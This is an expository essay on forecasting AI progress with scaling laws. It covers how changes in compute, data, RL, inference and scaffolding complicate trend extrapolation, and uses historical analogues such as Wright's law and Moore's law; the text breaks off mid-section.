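# Extrapolating AI progress when compute, data, algorithms and training methods change together

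## What is extrapolated, and which inputs now change

Extrapolating AI progress means fitting a curve to the improvement of past AI systems and extending it to systems that nobody has built yet. Developers do this before they commit to a large training run. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a run at the frontier costs about $500 million in computation alone. Governments and outside researchers extrapolate to plan for what AI systems may be able to do several years from now. The systems are mostly large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text and that developers then train further to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks.

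Extrapolation is most reliable when one input grows and the others stay fixed. That was roughly the case when the technique became well known, around 2020 to 2023. Developers now change several inputs at once.

### Inputs, loss and capability

Some forecasts extrapolate an input, usually training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Bengio and colleagues estimate that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year. A forecast of compute depends on forecasts of money, chips and electricity, and a separate estimate is needed of how much the extra compute will improve models.

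Other forecasts extrapolate loss, a model's average error in predicting text. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next, and loss is higher when the model gave the actual next token a lower probability. Researchers like loss because it changes smoothly and they can measure it on any text, but few people outside the field care about it for its own sake.

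People care about capability, and the simplest measure of it is a model's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks. Models soon reach the top of any single benchmark, which can then no longer show progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, avoids this problem with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from 41 benchmarks into a single score for each model. The method comes from educational testing, where it lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI uses models tested on several benchmarks to estimate how hard each benchmark is and how capable each model is, so a good result on a hard benchmark counts for more.

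METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses a more natural unit: the time a task takes a skilled human. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. In the 2025 data that Bengio and colleagues use, leading systems had an 80% time horizon of about 30 minutes on software tasks.

To predict capability from chips, a forecaster has to know how compute affects loss and how loss affects performance on tasks. Researchers understand the first relationship far better than the second.

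### A power law, and the forecast that worked

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates loss or a score to an input such as training compute, with the rest of the recipe held fixed. The recipe is everything that defines how a developer trains a model apart from its scale: the data, the architecture, the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters) and the stages of training. In its basic form the law is a power law with a floor:

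L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. E is the loss floor. *LLMs on the Line* (2025), a study of scaling laws and training data, defines it as the minimum loss in the limit of infinite model and data size. A is the removable loss (the part above E) at C = 1, and α sets how fast the removable loss shrinks as compute grows.

Suppose a developer trains three small models with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute and measures losses of 3.50, 3.10 and 2.78 (invented numbers). The first tenfold increase in compute reduced the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.32, which is 0.8 times as much. Under a power law, each further tenfold increase reduces the loss by 0.8 times as much as the one before, so 10^(−α) = 0.8 and α is about 0.097. If the increases continued forever, the reductions would total 0.40 / (1 − 0.8) = 2.00, so A = 2.00 and the floor is E = 3.50 − 2.00 = 1.50. For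 a run of a million units, 10,000 times the largest so far, the extrapolated loss is 1.50 + 2.00 × 0.8^6, or about 2.02.

Real fits use more runs and have to cope with noise, but they extrapolate in the same way. The developer assumes that the large run will share the E, A and α of the small ones, and those three numbers depend on the recipe. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* (Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues, 2024) describes scaling laws as reliable across compute scales for a single data distribution, but adds that less is known about how the predictions should change when the distribution does. A fit in C alone also assumes that the developer splits compute between a bigger model and more text by the same rule at every scale, and the early scaling laws disagreed about that rule. The fuller formula in *LLMs on the Line* has separate terms for the number of parameters and the number of training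 tokens.

The method's best-known success is predicting the final loss of GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the fitted formula as L(C) = aC^b + c, the same curve in different notation (b is negative and c is the floor). OpenAI fitted it to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and measured loss on an internal codebase that was not in the training set. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run started, without using any partial results. The prediction matched the final loss "with high accuracy", though OpenAI published only a graph and no number for the error.

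OpenAI says only that it held the methodology fixed, training the small models "using the same methodology". The test text and the form of the curve also stayed the same throughout. Outsiders cannot check more than that, because OpenAI withheld the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, dataset construction and training method. It did disclose that a large part of the project went into infrastructure and optimization methods that behave predictably at every scale, since a run of that size leaves no room for extensive tuning. OpenAI had therefore engineered the constancy that made the forecast possible, while an outsider could only assume it. *Retrospective on ‘GPT-4 Predictions’ After the Release of GPT-4* reviews one outside forecast, which explicitly assumed that GPT-4 would contain no significant algorithmic advances. Its author later judged the predicted loss fairly accurate.

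OpenAI also tried to forecast performance on tasks, with more mixed results. For HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, it set aside the 15 hardest problems, sorted the others into six groups by difficulty, and extrapolated the average logarithm of the pass rate from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The predictions were very accurate for the group it plotted and nearly as good for the others, except that GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest problems. On another task, Hindsight Neglect, smaller models had become worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. Task performance is hard to forecast partly because tasks respond to loss in different ways. *Loss-to-Loss Prediction* found that a fall in pretraining loss brought diminishing returns on some tasks and increasing returns on others.

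GPT-4 did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training, the further training that turns a predictor of text into an assistant. OpenAI concluded that the model's exam abilities came mainly from pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. So in 2023, the stage whose loss OpenAI could predict was also the one that mattered most for exam scores.

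### The inputs that developers now change

A regime is a period or range in which the recipe, or the way the inputs grow together, stays stable enough for one fit to hold. Developers can leave a regime by changing any of at least six things.

Pretraining compute has the longest record. Bengio and colleagues plot the compute used in leading training runs from 2012 to 2025. By 2025, the largest run had probably passed 10^26 FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT until GPT-5.

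Training data has also grown, by about 2.5 times a year, from billions of data points to trillions. Its quality is harder to quantify. Developers filter text, remove duplicates, adjust the mixture and increasingly add synthetic data generated by algorithms or other models. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), a set of estimates by one researcher at an AI safety organisation, dates a shift of effort towards better data and reinforcement learning to the two or three years before May 2025.

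The architecture, a model's internal design, looks like the most stable of the six, since most leading models are still transformers, a design from 2017. Developers have still changed a lot within that design. They have lengthened the context, the amount of text a model can take in at once. Sparse models, which use only a fraction of their parameters on any given token, became more common among leading open models in 2024 and 2025.

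Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a model tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it according to how well it did. GPT-4 was already trained with a form of RL based on human preferences in 2023, but RL used little compute then. Until recently, most language models received about 100 times more compute in pretraining than in post-training. According to Epoch AI, this changed around September 2024, when researchers found ways to improve models with much more RL, especially on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. RL compute has grown steeply since then. Redwood Research cites an OpenAI graph showing that o3, a 2025 reasoning model, used ten times the RL compute of its predecessor, o1.

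The same reasoning models also increased the use of inference compute, the computation a finished model uses to answer, for example by reasoning at length before it replies. A model now has a curve of scores against effort rather than a single score, so a forecaster must choose which point on the curve to use in a trend line. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports the highest score at any effort setting in its evaluations of the company's September 2026 model.

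The last input is the tools and software around the model, which developers call scaffolding or a harness. These let the model plan, use a computer, keep notes and pursue a goal over many steps. They became prominent with the coding and computer-use agents of 2025, though in May of that year Redwood Research thought scaffolding had so far added very little on general software engineering. Scaffolding can still complicate comparisons, because a score reflects the model and harness together. For example, OpenAI reports 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a test in unfamiliar interactive environments, from a run in its own harness with two settings changed to match real-world use better.

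These inputs do not all affect the same measure. Better optimizers and architectures lower the loss. RL, longer context, inference software and scaffolding can improve task performance without changing the loss, and Redwood Research suspects that better data also improves task performance much more than it improves loss. A curve like GPT-4's might therefore keep predicting loss well while becoming less useful for forecasting what models can do.

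### GPT-5 and the compute axis

Each GPT model up to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) used more training compute than its predecessor. If GPT-5, released in August 2025, had followed this pattern, it would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining, according to the AI news outlet Transformer. Epoch AI judged in September 2025 that GPT-5 had very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, though it warned that the exact numbers are uncertain. GPT-5 still scored higher than GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions.

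The main reason was price. Epoch AI estimates that the new post-training techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its illustration, spending $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on older post-training gives about the same performance as spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on the new techniques. Epoch calls the tenfold figure rough because it rests on limited data and varies with the benchmark.

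That explains why a smaller run could win, but not why OpenAI didn't apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch's explanation is that RL at that scale needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive on big models, and a stock of good training tasks that OpenAI probably did not have. OpenAI was also under time pressure from rivals, including Anthropic, whose models had been beating its own at coding. It was short of chips too. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would have used around half of OpenAI's GPUs for three months, when the company also needed them to serve users and run experiments. All of this is inference by outsiders, as OpenAI has not published the compute used for either model.

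There is little evidence that pretraining had stopped working, though GPT-4.5's lukewarm reception encouraged that view. In a personal blog post, *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow fitted benchmark performance to pretraining compute across eight Llama 3 models that Meta released within eight months of 2024, then extrapolated the fit to a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute. GPT-4.5 scored on or above the line. Using one company's models to judge another's is a loose test, but if the result is right, the old fit still described models that followed the old recipe, which the best models no longer did.

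Training compute, the horizontal axis, is also hard to define. Epoch counts only the final training run. If experiments are included, GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5, since OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. It is also unclear whether a small model's total should include the compute of a large model that generated its training data.

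The new arrangement was also unlikely to last. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up the new kind of post-training tenfold every four months. At that pace, a stage that starts at a hundredth of pretraining compute matches it in eight months, and further growth then takes as much compute as growth in pretraining did. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has since described GPT-6 Astra as the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. Epoch had estimated that GPT-4.5 used between 40,000 and 100,000 chips of an older type. The increase is consistent with Epoch's prediction, although chip counts don't directly measure training compute.

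A forecaster who fitted capability to training compute on models from before 2024 would have wrongly placed GPT-5 below GPT-4.5. But in May 2025 Redwood Research described the trend in METR's time horizon over calendar time as "surprisingly smooth", even though the sources of the gains had probably changed. The shift towards RL seems to have made the compute trend fail, while the calendar trend held for at least a while. When does a trend fitted under one training regime hold under the next?

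## Why a trend cannot be divided among inputs that grew together

A trend can survive a change of training regime by luck, when a gain from one input makes up for a loss from another. To predict whether that will happen, a forecaster has to know how much each input contributed to the trend, which can't be worked out from a record in which all the inputs grew steadily together.

The simplest version of the problem has two inputs, training compute and everything else:

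y = a + b·ln C + g·t

Here y is capability, C is training compute, t is time in years and a is the starting level. The natural logarithm ln C rises by the same amount whenever compute grows by the same factor, so b determines how many points y gains when compute is multiplied by a given factor. The number of points gained each year from everything else, including better data, better algorithms, more reinforcement learning and better scaffolding, is g.

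If compute grows by a constant factor every year, ln C rises by a fixed amount k each year. At the fivefold annual growth that Bengio and colleagues estimate, k is ln 5, or about 1.61. The past trend is then a straight line with slope b·k + g. Every pair of b and g that gives the same value of b·k + g fits that line equally well, and another ten years of the same growth would not help us choose between them. This problem is called collinearity, and it occurs when inputs rise together so closely that we cannot tell from the data what each contributed.

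### Three worlds with the same past

In three hypothetical worlds, capability has risen by 15 points a year. In world A, compute contributes 12 of those points and everything else contributes 3. In world B, compute contributes 4 and everything else 11. World C has the same split as B, but the 11 points from everything else also scale with compute growth, perhaps because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments and need more chips every year to keep finding them.

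If compute keeps growing at its old rate, capability rises by 45 points over three years in all three worlds. If compute's logarithmic growth rate halves instead, compute grows by a factor of about 2.2 a year rather than 5.

| | Points a year from compute | Points a year from everything else | Three-year gain, nothing changes | Three-year gain, compute's logarithmic growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
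| World A | 12 | 3 | 45 | 27 |
| World B | 4 | 11 | 45 | 39 |
| World C | 4 | 11, scaling with compute growth | 45 | 22.5 |

A forecaster who expects the mix of inputs to stay the same needs only the sum b·k + g, which past data provide. A wrong belief about the split between the two terms would not change the forecast. If one input starts growing faster or slower, the forecaster needs to know b and g separately, and whether g depends on compute. A government considering a limit on the growth of training compute needs this information, because the same limit would reduce progress over three years by 18 points in world A and by 6 in world B.

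Dropping one of the inputs from the fit only hides the problem, because a fit to either the calendar or compute alone will match the data perfectly until compute slows. Someone who fits capability to the calendar alone will forecast 45 points whatever happens to compute. Someone who fits it to compute alone will attribute all 15 points a year to compute and forecast 22.5 points after the slowdown, which is right in world C and too low in A and B.

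Real compute doesn't grow at exactly the same rate every year, and the departures from its trend do carry some information about b. Usually they carry very little. The standard error of b, the typical size of the error in its estimate, is

σ / √(Σr²)

where σ is the scatter of scores around the fitted equation and r is each model's departure from the compute trend, in logarithmic units. Say there are 20 models spread evenly over four years, their scores scatter by 3 points, and their compute is typically about 20% off trend. The forecaster then knows the total slope to within about 0.6 points a year, but compute's contribution only to within about 5.4. Worlds A and B differ by 8 points a year in that contribution, which is only one and a half standard errors.

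Models far from the compute trend would therefore improve this estimate much more than another year of models close to it. GPT-5 was such a model, but it departed from the trend because OpenAI had changed the recipe, so its score doesn't isolate b either.

### Where the equation itself can fail

So far we have assumed that the equation is correct and only its numbers are unknown, but it may also omit a variable. An omitted variable is a cause that the equation leaves out and that moves with an input it includes, so the effects of both are attributed to the included input. For example, American yards built Liberty ships in large numbers during the Second World War, and the hours of labour per ship fell a long way. In 1965, Rapping attributed the fall to learning from experience. *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?* (Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer, 2020) recounts that Thompson assembled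 better figures on the yards' equipment in 2001 and found that most of the improvement in labour productivity had come from additional capital. Experience and equipment had accumulated together, and Rapping had poor data on the equipment.

An AI developer with more money for chips also has more money for data. If the forecaster has no measure of data quality, b will include some of its effect. The g·t term doesn't fix this, because it captures only what improves at a steady rate over time and misses any advantage that richer developers have over others in the same year.

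A different problem arises when inputs interact, so that the effect of one depends on the level of another. Suppose that in a dry field irrigation alone adds one tonne to the harvest, fertiliser alone adds one tonne, and the two together add four. Irrigation gets credit for one tonne of the four if the farmer irrigates first, but three if the farmer fertilises first. Better data can't reveal irrigation's true share because there isn't one, although there is a definite answer to how much the harvest would fall without irrigation, which is three tonnes. The same problem arises in AI if a new training method helps a large model more than a small one, and some experiments suggest that certain algorithmic gains do depend on compute. The equation would then need a term that multiplies the two inputs, which adds one more number to estimate from the same straight line.

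The relation behind a trend can also change partway through the record, and the date when it changes is called a structural break. In *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density*, Burg and Ausubel (2021) fitted two exponential phases to the densest chip from Fairchild or Intel in each year from 1959 to 2013. In their fit, the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled every 17 months before 1973 and every 33 months from then on. A forecaster who extended the earlier pace for ten years from the break would have expected chips about 130 times as dense, while the later pace gives about 12 times. Dropping the data from before a break avoids this error but leaves fewer points to fit, and the same trade-off arises in choosing the fitting window for AI trends.

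Sometimes the change that a forecaster wants to study causes the break. The economist Robert Lucas made this point, now called the Lucas critique, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976). One of his examples is a tax credit for companies that buy equipment. Economists had estimated how companies respond to the price of equipment, then predicted a credit's effect by treating it as a permanent price cut. But governments often mean such credits to be temporary, and a company that expects a credit to disappear has a reason to buy now what it would have bought later. In Lucas's simplified model, a credit that lasts one year on average and returns after about five raises desired capital roughly 4.5 times as much as the standard method predicted. He thought the true ratio was probably somewhat smaller, because companies can't adjust within a year as the model assumes. The standard method relied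 on how companies had behaved under the old policy, and they had no reason to keep behaving that way once the policy changed.

Lucas accepted that the economic models of his day were good at short-term forecasts, but noted that forecasters kept them accurate partly by re-estimating the equations and by shifting the intercept whenever recent errors ran in one direction. A model maintained this way can track a drifting economy closely and still fail to predict the effects of an untried policy. Similarly, if forecasters refit an AI trend line after every major release, its good record at predicting six months ahead is weak evidence about what would happen if compute growth slowed.

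In AI, developers are the ones who adapt. If chips became scarce, a developer could put more researchers to work on efficiency. Then g would rise as b·k fell, and even world B's forecast of 39 points would be too low. Or the scarcity could leave those researchers with too few chips to run their experiments, which would bring the result closer to world C. Past data can't show which effect would be larger, because they come from a period when chips were plentiful.

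### Moore's law and Wright's law

Economists and engineers have argued over a similar problem for decades. Moore's law was originally about the number of components on a chip, but its general form is that a technology's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, is that cost falls by a constant percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units made so far. The difference matters for policy because a government can make solar panels cheaper sooner by buying more of them if Wright's law is causal, but not if cost depends only on time.

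When production grows exponentially, cost data can't distinguish the two. Sahal pointed this out in 1979, and the proof takes two lines. Let cost fall exponentially with time while cumulative production Z rises exponentially:

cost = c₀·e^(−mt) and Z = Z₀·e^(nt)

Solving the second equation for t and putting the result into the first gives

cost = c₀·(Z/Z₀)^(−m/n)

This is Wright's law, with an exponent of m/n. If cost falls by 20% every two years and cumulative production doubles every two years, then cost also falls by 20% per doubling. Both descriptions are exactly true, and their predictions differ only if production stops growing exponentially.

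Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, checked whether real technologies behave this way. They collected annual costs and production for 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium and transistors, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. Cumulative production grew roughly exponentially for almost all of them. They then compared each technology's measured Wright exponent with the m/n calculated from its two growth rates, and the two values were generally very close.

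The two laws also forecast about equally well. Nagy and colleagues tested them by hindcasting, which means fitting each law to the data up to some past year, forecasting the later years and measuring the error. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind, and the errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) later compared the two laws and found that their errors for a given technology usually have the same sign and a similar size, so their agreement about a forecast is only weak evidence that the forecast is right.

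The economist William Nordhaus proposed a model that puts both time and cumulative production into one equation and estimates their effects from the data. It has the same form as y = a + b·ln C + g·t, with the logarithm of cost in place of capability and cumulative production in place of compute. Nagy and colleagues found that it fitted past data well but made large, inconsistent errors on years left out of the fit. They attributed the errors to over-fitting and dropped the model from their comparison. Because time and cumulative production are collinear, the fit divides the trend between them largely on the basis of noise, and the forecast becomes less accurate when they later stop growing together.

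Cumulative production makes the problem worse because it is a running total, so a year of low output barely affects it. Its logarithm plotted against time is almost a straight line even when annual output is erratic. To separate the two laws, researchers need a period when output rose and fell steeply for reasons unrelated to cost.

Lafond and colleagues found a case where experience and time did not increase together in American military production during the Second World War. In ordinary markets, falling prices cause people to buy more, so production is partly an effect of falling cost. Wartime production largely avoids this problem because demand came from the needs of the war. Output rose quickly and then levelled off or fell. Ford, for example, began making its M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached 400 a month by September and had cut production sharply by the next spring. The hours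 of labour per car kept falling throughout, so current output can't have driven them down. Once production slowed, experience accumulated more slowly while time passed at the same rate, so explaining costs by experience no longer gave the same results as explaining them by time.

Lafond and colleagues used 152 series of labour productivity, mostly for aircraft; early and late unit costs for 523 military products; and price indices for contracts in branches of the War Department. They regressed the change in cost on the growth of experience and a steady time trend. Time accounted for about 33% of the fall in cost in the labour data, 60% in the unit costs and 54% in the contract prices. They conclude that experience and time mattered about equally.

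Even this unusual episode gave a fairly imprecise answer. When the researchers allowed each branch its own time trend, the estimated effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, although the margin of error was wide enough to include their main estimate. They also had no monthly figures on research spending, which grew very fast during the war and could have lowered costs through either term. The time term in such a regression captures whatever the researchers didn't measure, and so does g·t in the AI equation.

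AI has had no natural experiment as clean as the war. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more compute, so compute is partly a result of the progress that forecasters want to explain with it. A sudden restriction on chip supply would be closer to a natural experiment, provided it was not a response to how quickly the models were improving.

### The case for extrapolating the total

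Perhaps forecasters shouldn't try to divide the trend. A single method often follows an S-curve, improving slowly at first, then quickly, then flattening as it reaches its limits. If another method takes over at about that point, the total keeps rising. Someone who understands the current method well may correctly foresee that it will flatten but wrongly conclude that progress will stop. To avoid that mistake while forecasting each method separately, they would have to predict inventions. They could forecast the total knowing only how quickly useful inventions have been arriving.

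Burg and Ausubel, for example, found that two exponential phases fitted the growth of chip density poorly, with every observation since 1999 well above the curve. Six successive S-curves fitted better, even after a penalty for the extra parameters. They link most of these waves to particular technologies, such as the planar transistor, silicon gates and deep-ultraviolet lithography. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold in about six years and then barely changed for at least three. Nobody in 1965 could have listed those technologies, yet the long upward trend was already visible. The exact number of waves is somewhat uncertain, because the algorithm that set the fit's starting points searched for a steep rise followed by several flat years.

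Totals also tend to be steadier than their parts for a statistical reason. Suppose nine independent sources of progress each add 1.67 points a year on average, with a typical variation of 1 point, or 60% of the average. Their total is 15 points a year with a typical variation of 3 points, or 20%. Developers can smooth the total further by spending more on one input when another gives less for the money, as OpenAI did when it put reinforcement learning ahead of a larger pretraining run for GPT-5. The contribution of each input can then change a lot while the total hardly changes.

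The record for other technologies supports this. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied cost data for 53 technologies and modelled each as a random walk with drift, meaning that the logarithm of cost changes every year by a steady amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. In hindcasts, the errors for many technologies and horizons followed a single distribution once they were rescaled using the model. A forecaster can therefore estimate how wrong an extrapolation is likely to be without knowing why the cost fell. But the range of likely costs soon becomes wide. Using solar data up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected a cost of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for 2020, with an expected error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

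The blog essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) applies the argument to AI. It accepts that every exponential eventually flattens, but points to forecasters who predicted the flattening far too early, including a long series of official projections that the growth of solar power was about to level off. The essay recommends understanding the process behind a trend if possible, and otherwise using Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that a process will on average last about as long again as it already has. If the current era of AI progress began in 2019, the rule gives a median forecast of about seven more years and a 22% chance of a change within two years.

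That calculation depends on its starting date. The essay counts from the beginning of large-scale training, but Epoch AI dates the turn to large-scale reinforcement learning to September 2024. If the relevant process began then, the trend is about two years old, and the same rule gives even odds of a change within the next two years. To pick a date, a forecaster must decide whether the new training methods continued the old trend or started another one, which is the question that treating the trend as a black box was meant to avoid.

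The broader argument is right about many technologies, but it depends on new methods arriving before the old ones run out, which doesn't always happen. The airspeed record, which the essay describes as three or four generations of engine technology, rose this way for decades. Then ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 km/h, nobody had a strong enough reason to pay for a successor, and the record stopped rising. The earlier, smooth part of the curve showed no sign of this, but an engineer who knew the limits of ramjets and an economist who knew the demand for faster aircraft could have predicted it together.

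For the waves to average out, the forecast also has to cover several of them, or they have to overlap. Growth in chip density looks smooth over forty years, but over three years density could multiply several times or barely change, depending on which part of a wave those years covered. If one or two methods supply most of the recent progress in AI, a forecast for the next two years is mainly a forecast about those methods, because two years is too short for the waves to average out.

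Independence matters most. If the nine sources in the example share a cause that gives their yearly variations a correlation of 0.5, the typical variation of the total rises from 3 points a year to 6.7. In AI, money and compute are shared causes. Pretraining, reinforcement learning, synthetic data and the experiments that lead to better algorithms all use chips. If one method disappoints, developers can move its chips to another, but moving chips can't make up for an overall shortage.

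We can learn little about that case from other technologies. Nagy and colleagues note that annual production rarely fell much in their database, so their hindcasts mostly tested extrapolation while the inputs kept growing as before. Burg and Ausubel write that each new wave of growth in chip density required exponentially growing investment in research and development. A smooth total like this partly reflects budgets. If AI's waves also need ever larger budgets, a slowdown in spending would weaken all of them at once, and the three-year gain would be closer to world C's 22.5 points than to 45.

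## What happens to a fitted scaling curve when the training recipe changes

In an experiment, unlike in the historical record, a researcher can change one input and hold the others fixed. Researchers usually train a set of models, fit a curve to the results, change one part of the recipe, then train the set again and check whether the old curve still fits. One curve can take dozens of training runs, so nearly all of this work uses small models.

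### The Kaplan and Chinchilla laws

The best-known case began as a disagreement over how to divide a larger compute budget between a bigger model and more training text. Training compute is roughly C = 6·N·D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., OpenAI, 2020) concluded that the best N grows as C^0.73. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., DeepMind, 2022) put the exponent at about 0.5. With 100 times the compute, the first exponent gives about 29 times the parameters and 3.5 times the text, while the second gives ten times as much of each.

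Kaplan's law influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Then Hoffmann's group trained Chinchilla, a model with about 70 billion parameters that outperformed larger models trained with similar compute. Later work confirmed that Hoffmann's allocation was better, so switching to it was itself an efficiency gain. But nobody had explained why the two groups had fitted such different exponents to the same kind of model.

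Hoffmann's group blamed the learning rate, which sets how much the optimizer adjusts the parameters at each step. It normally falls towards the end of a run, but Kaplan's group had not matched that decline to the length of each run. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), using over 900 training runs on models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. They reproduced Kaplan's setup and then corrected it in stages. These are their results on RefinedWeb, a collection of web text, with the growth in model size that each exponent implies. R² is the share of the variation that a fit accounts for, so 1 is a perfect fit.

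| Stage | Exponent | Growth in best model size with 100 times the compute | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan's setup | 0.835 | 47 times | 0.999 |
| Count the last layer's computation | 0.706 | 26 times | 0.998 |
| Shorten the warm-up for small models | 0.602 | 16 times | 0.993 |
| Match the learning-rate decline to each run | 0.571 | 14 times | 0.998 |
| Tune the optimizer for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 | 10 times | 0.997 |

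The top row is above 0.73 because Kaplan's group got that figure by adjusting a measured 0.88 for batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates. The learning-rate decline changed the exponent by only about 0.03. The other corrections mattered more, and all affected small models most. Kaplan's group had left the last layer out of the compute count, which understated the total by roughly 10% for larger models and 90% for the smallest. They had also given every model the same warm-up, an initial period in which the learning rate rises. For some small models, it lasted about as long as the best complete run, or longer. The fixed batch size also meant that small models got only a few hundred updates.

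These errors shrank as the models grew, so they changed the slope of the line. An error that affected every model equally would only have moved the line up or down. The mistake wasn't visible in the R², which was 0.999 for the wrong exponent and 0.997 for the right one.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by calculation. They took Hoffmann's fitted loss formula and simulated what Kaplan's group would have measured if the formula were true. They counted parameters Kaplan's way, without the embedding layers that convert tokens into numbers, and used only Kaplan's range of model sizes, up to about 1.6 billion parameters. The simulated exponent was between 0.74 and 0.78. The relationship is not a power law in Kaplan's units, because embeddings make up about half of a small model and almost none of a large one. Kaplan's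 exponent was therefore roughly right for the models his group trained, but it should not have been extended to larger models.

The two explanations don't agree completely. Porian and colleagues point out that Pearce and Song missed the warm-up problem, which is why Pearce and Song's method gives an exponent near the adjusted 0.73 rather than the original 0.88. But both studies support Hoffmann's exponent. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) also support it in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*. They deliberately introduced errors into Chinchilla's parameter counts and found that the main results survived sizeable ones. Additive and systematic errors affected the results most. That fits what happened with Kaplan's exponent, because adding the same amount to every count changes a small model's count by a far larger proportion than a large model's.

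Hoffmann's law can still fail for models with a different ratio of tokens to parameters from the models used to fit it. If every model in a fit has the same ratio, N and D are perfectly collinear. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested fits of this kind on models with other ratios. The mean R² was 0.78 for Chinchilla's formula and 0.50 for Kaplan's, although part of Kaplan's shortfall came from fits in which the software got stuck near its starting values. Since 2022, developers have moved far from Hoffmann's ratio, often training smaller models on more text than his law recommends because smaller models are cheaper to run. A law fitted only at the recommended ratio is therefore weak evidence about the models they now build.

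The choice of formula adds more uncertainty. In one comparison in *Skaling* (2026), Chinchilla's formula and a newer one had R² values of 0.995 and 0.998 on the data used for fitting. On larger models, the older formula's error was about three times the newer one's. But on the points farthest from the fitted range, which matter most to a forecaster, the two did about equally badly.

### Curves that bend

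Sometimes the curve bends even though nobody has changed the recipe. Performance may stay near chance while a model grows and then improve quickly, or get worse before it gets better. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several power laws smoothly. With one bend, or break, it is

y = a + b·x^(−c₀)·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c·f)

Here y is the measure of performance, such as an error rate, x is the input that grows, and a is the limit that y approaches. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the first segment has slope −c₀. The break is at x = d, c is the change in slope, and f sets how gradual the change is. Each further break multiplies the second term by another bracketed factor with its own d, c and f. Without any breaks, the formula is a power law with a floor.

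Data from before a sharp break contain almost no information about it. With c = 0.3 and f = 0.25, the bracket is 1.0001 at a tenth of the break point (x/d = 0.1), which changes the second term by less than a thousandth of one percent. No experiment could detect that among the random differences between training runs. At ten times the break point, the bracket halves the second term. A forecaster with data only up to d/10 would therefore fit an ordinary power law almost perfectly, but the forecast for 10d would be wrong by a factor of two in the part of the error that scaling can remove. A gradual break has a larger early effect. With f = 1, the effect at d/10 is about 3%, which careful measurements might detect.

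Caballero and colleagues compared the formula with four simpler ones and found that it extrapolated best on 69% of image-classification tasks and 75% of language tasks. In most of their tests, however, the points used for fitting already included the region around a break. When they trained models to add four-digit numbers, the break came at about 415 training examples, and they could predict the rest of the curve accurately only when the fitted points extended to at least 720 examples.

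Fitting one break doesn't help predict the next, because the next has three constants of its own and the old data constrain none of them. Adding breaks improves the fit to past data, but with enough of them the formula can match any smooth curve, so a close fit is no longer evidence for the forecast. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) also treats extrapolations from this formula as inherently uncertain.

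A change in the training recipe is harder to handle because the formula assumes that y depends only on x. For example, the turn to large-scale reinforcement learning was not tied to a particular amount of compute, so no one could have used earlier runs to estimate where on the curve it would occur.

### New architectures and new data

Some relationships do survive a change of recipe. Suppose we ignore compute and plot a model's loss on one collection of text against its loss on another, or against its loss on the correct answers to test questions. The result is a loss-to-loss curve, which usually has the form

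L_y = K·(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

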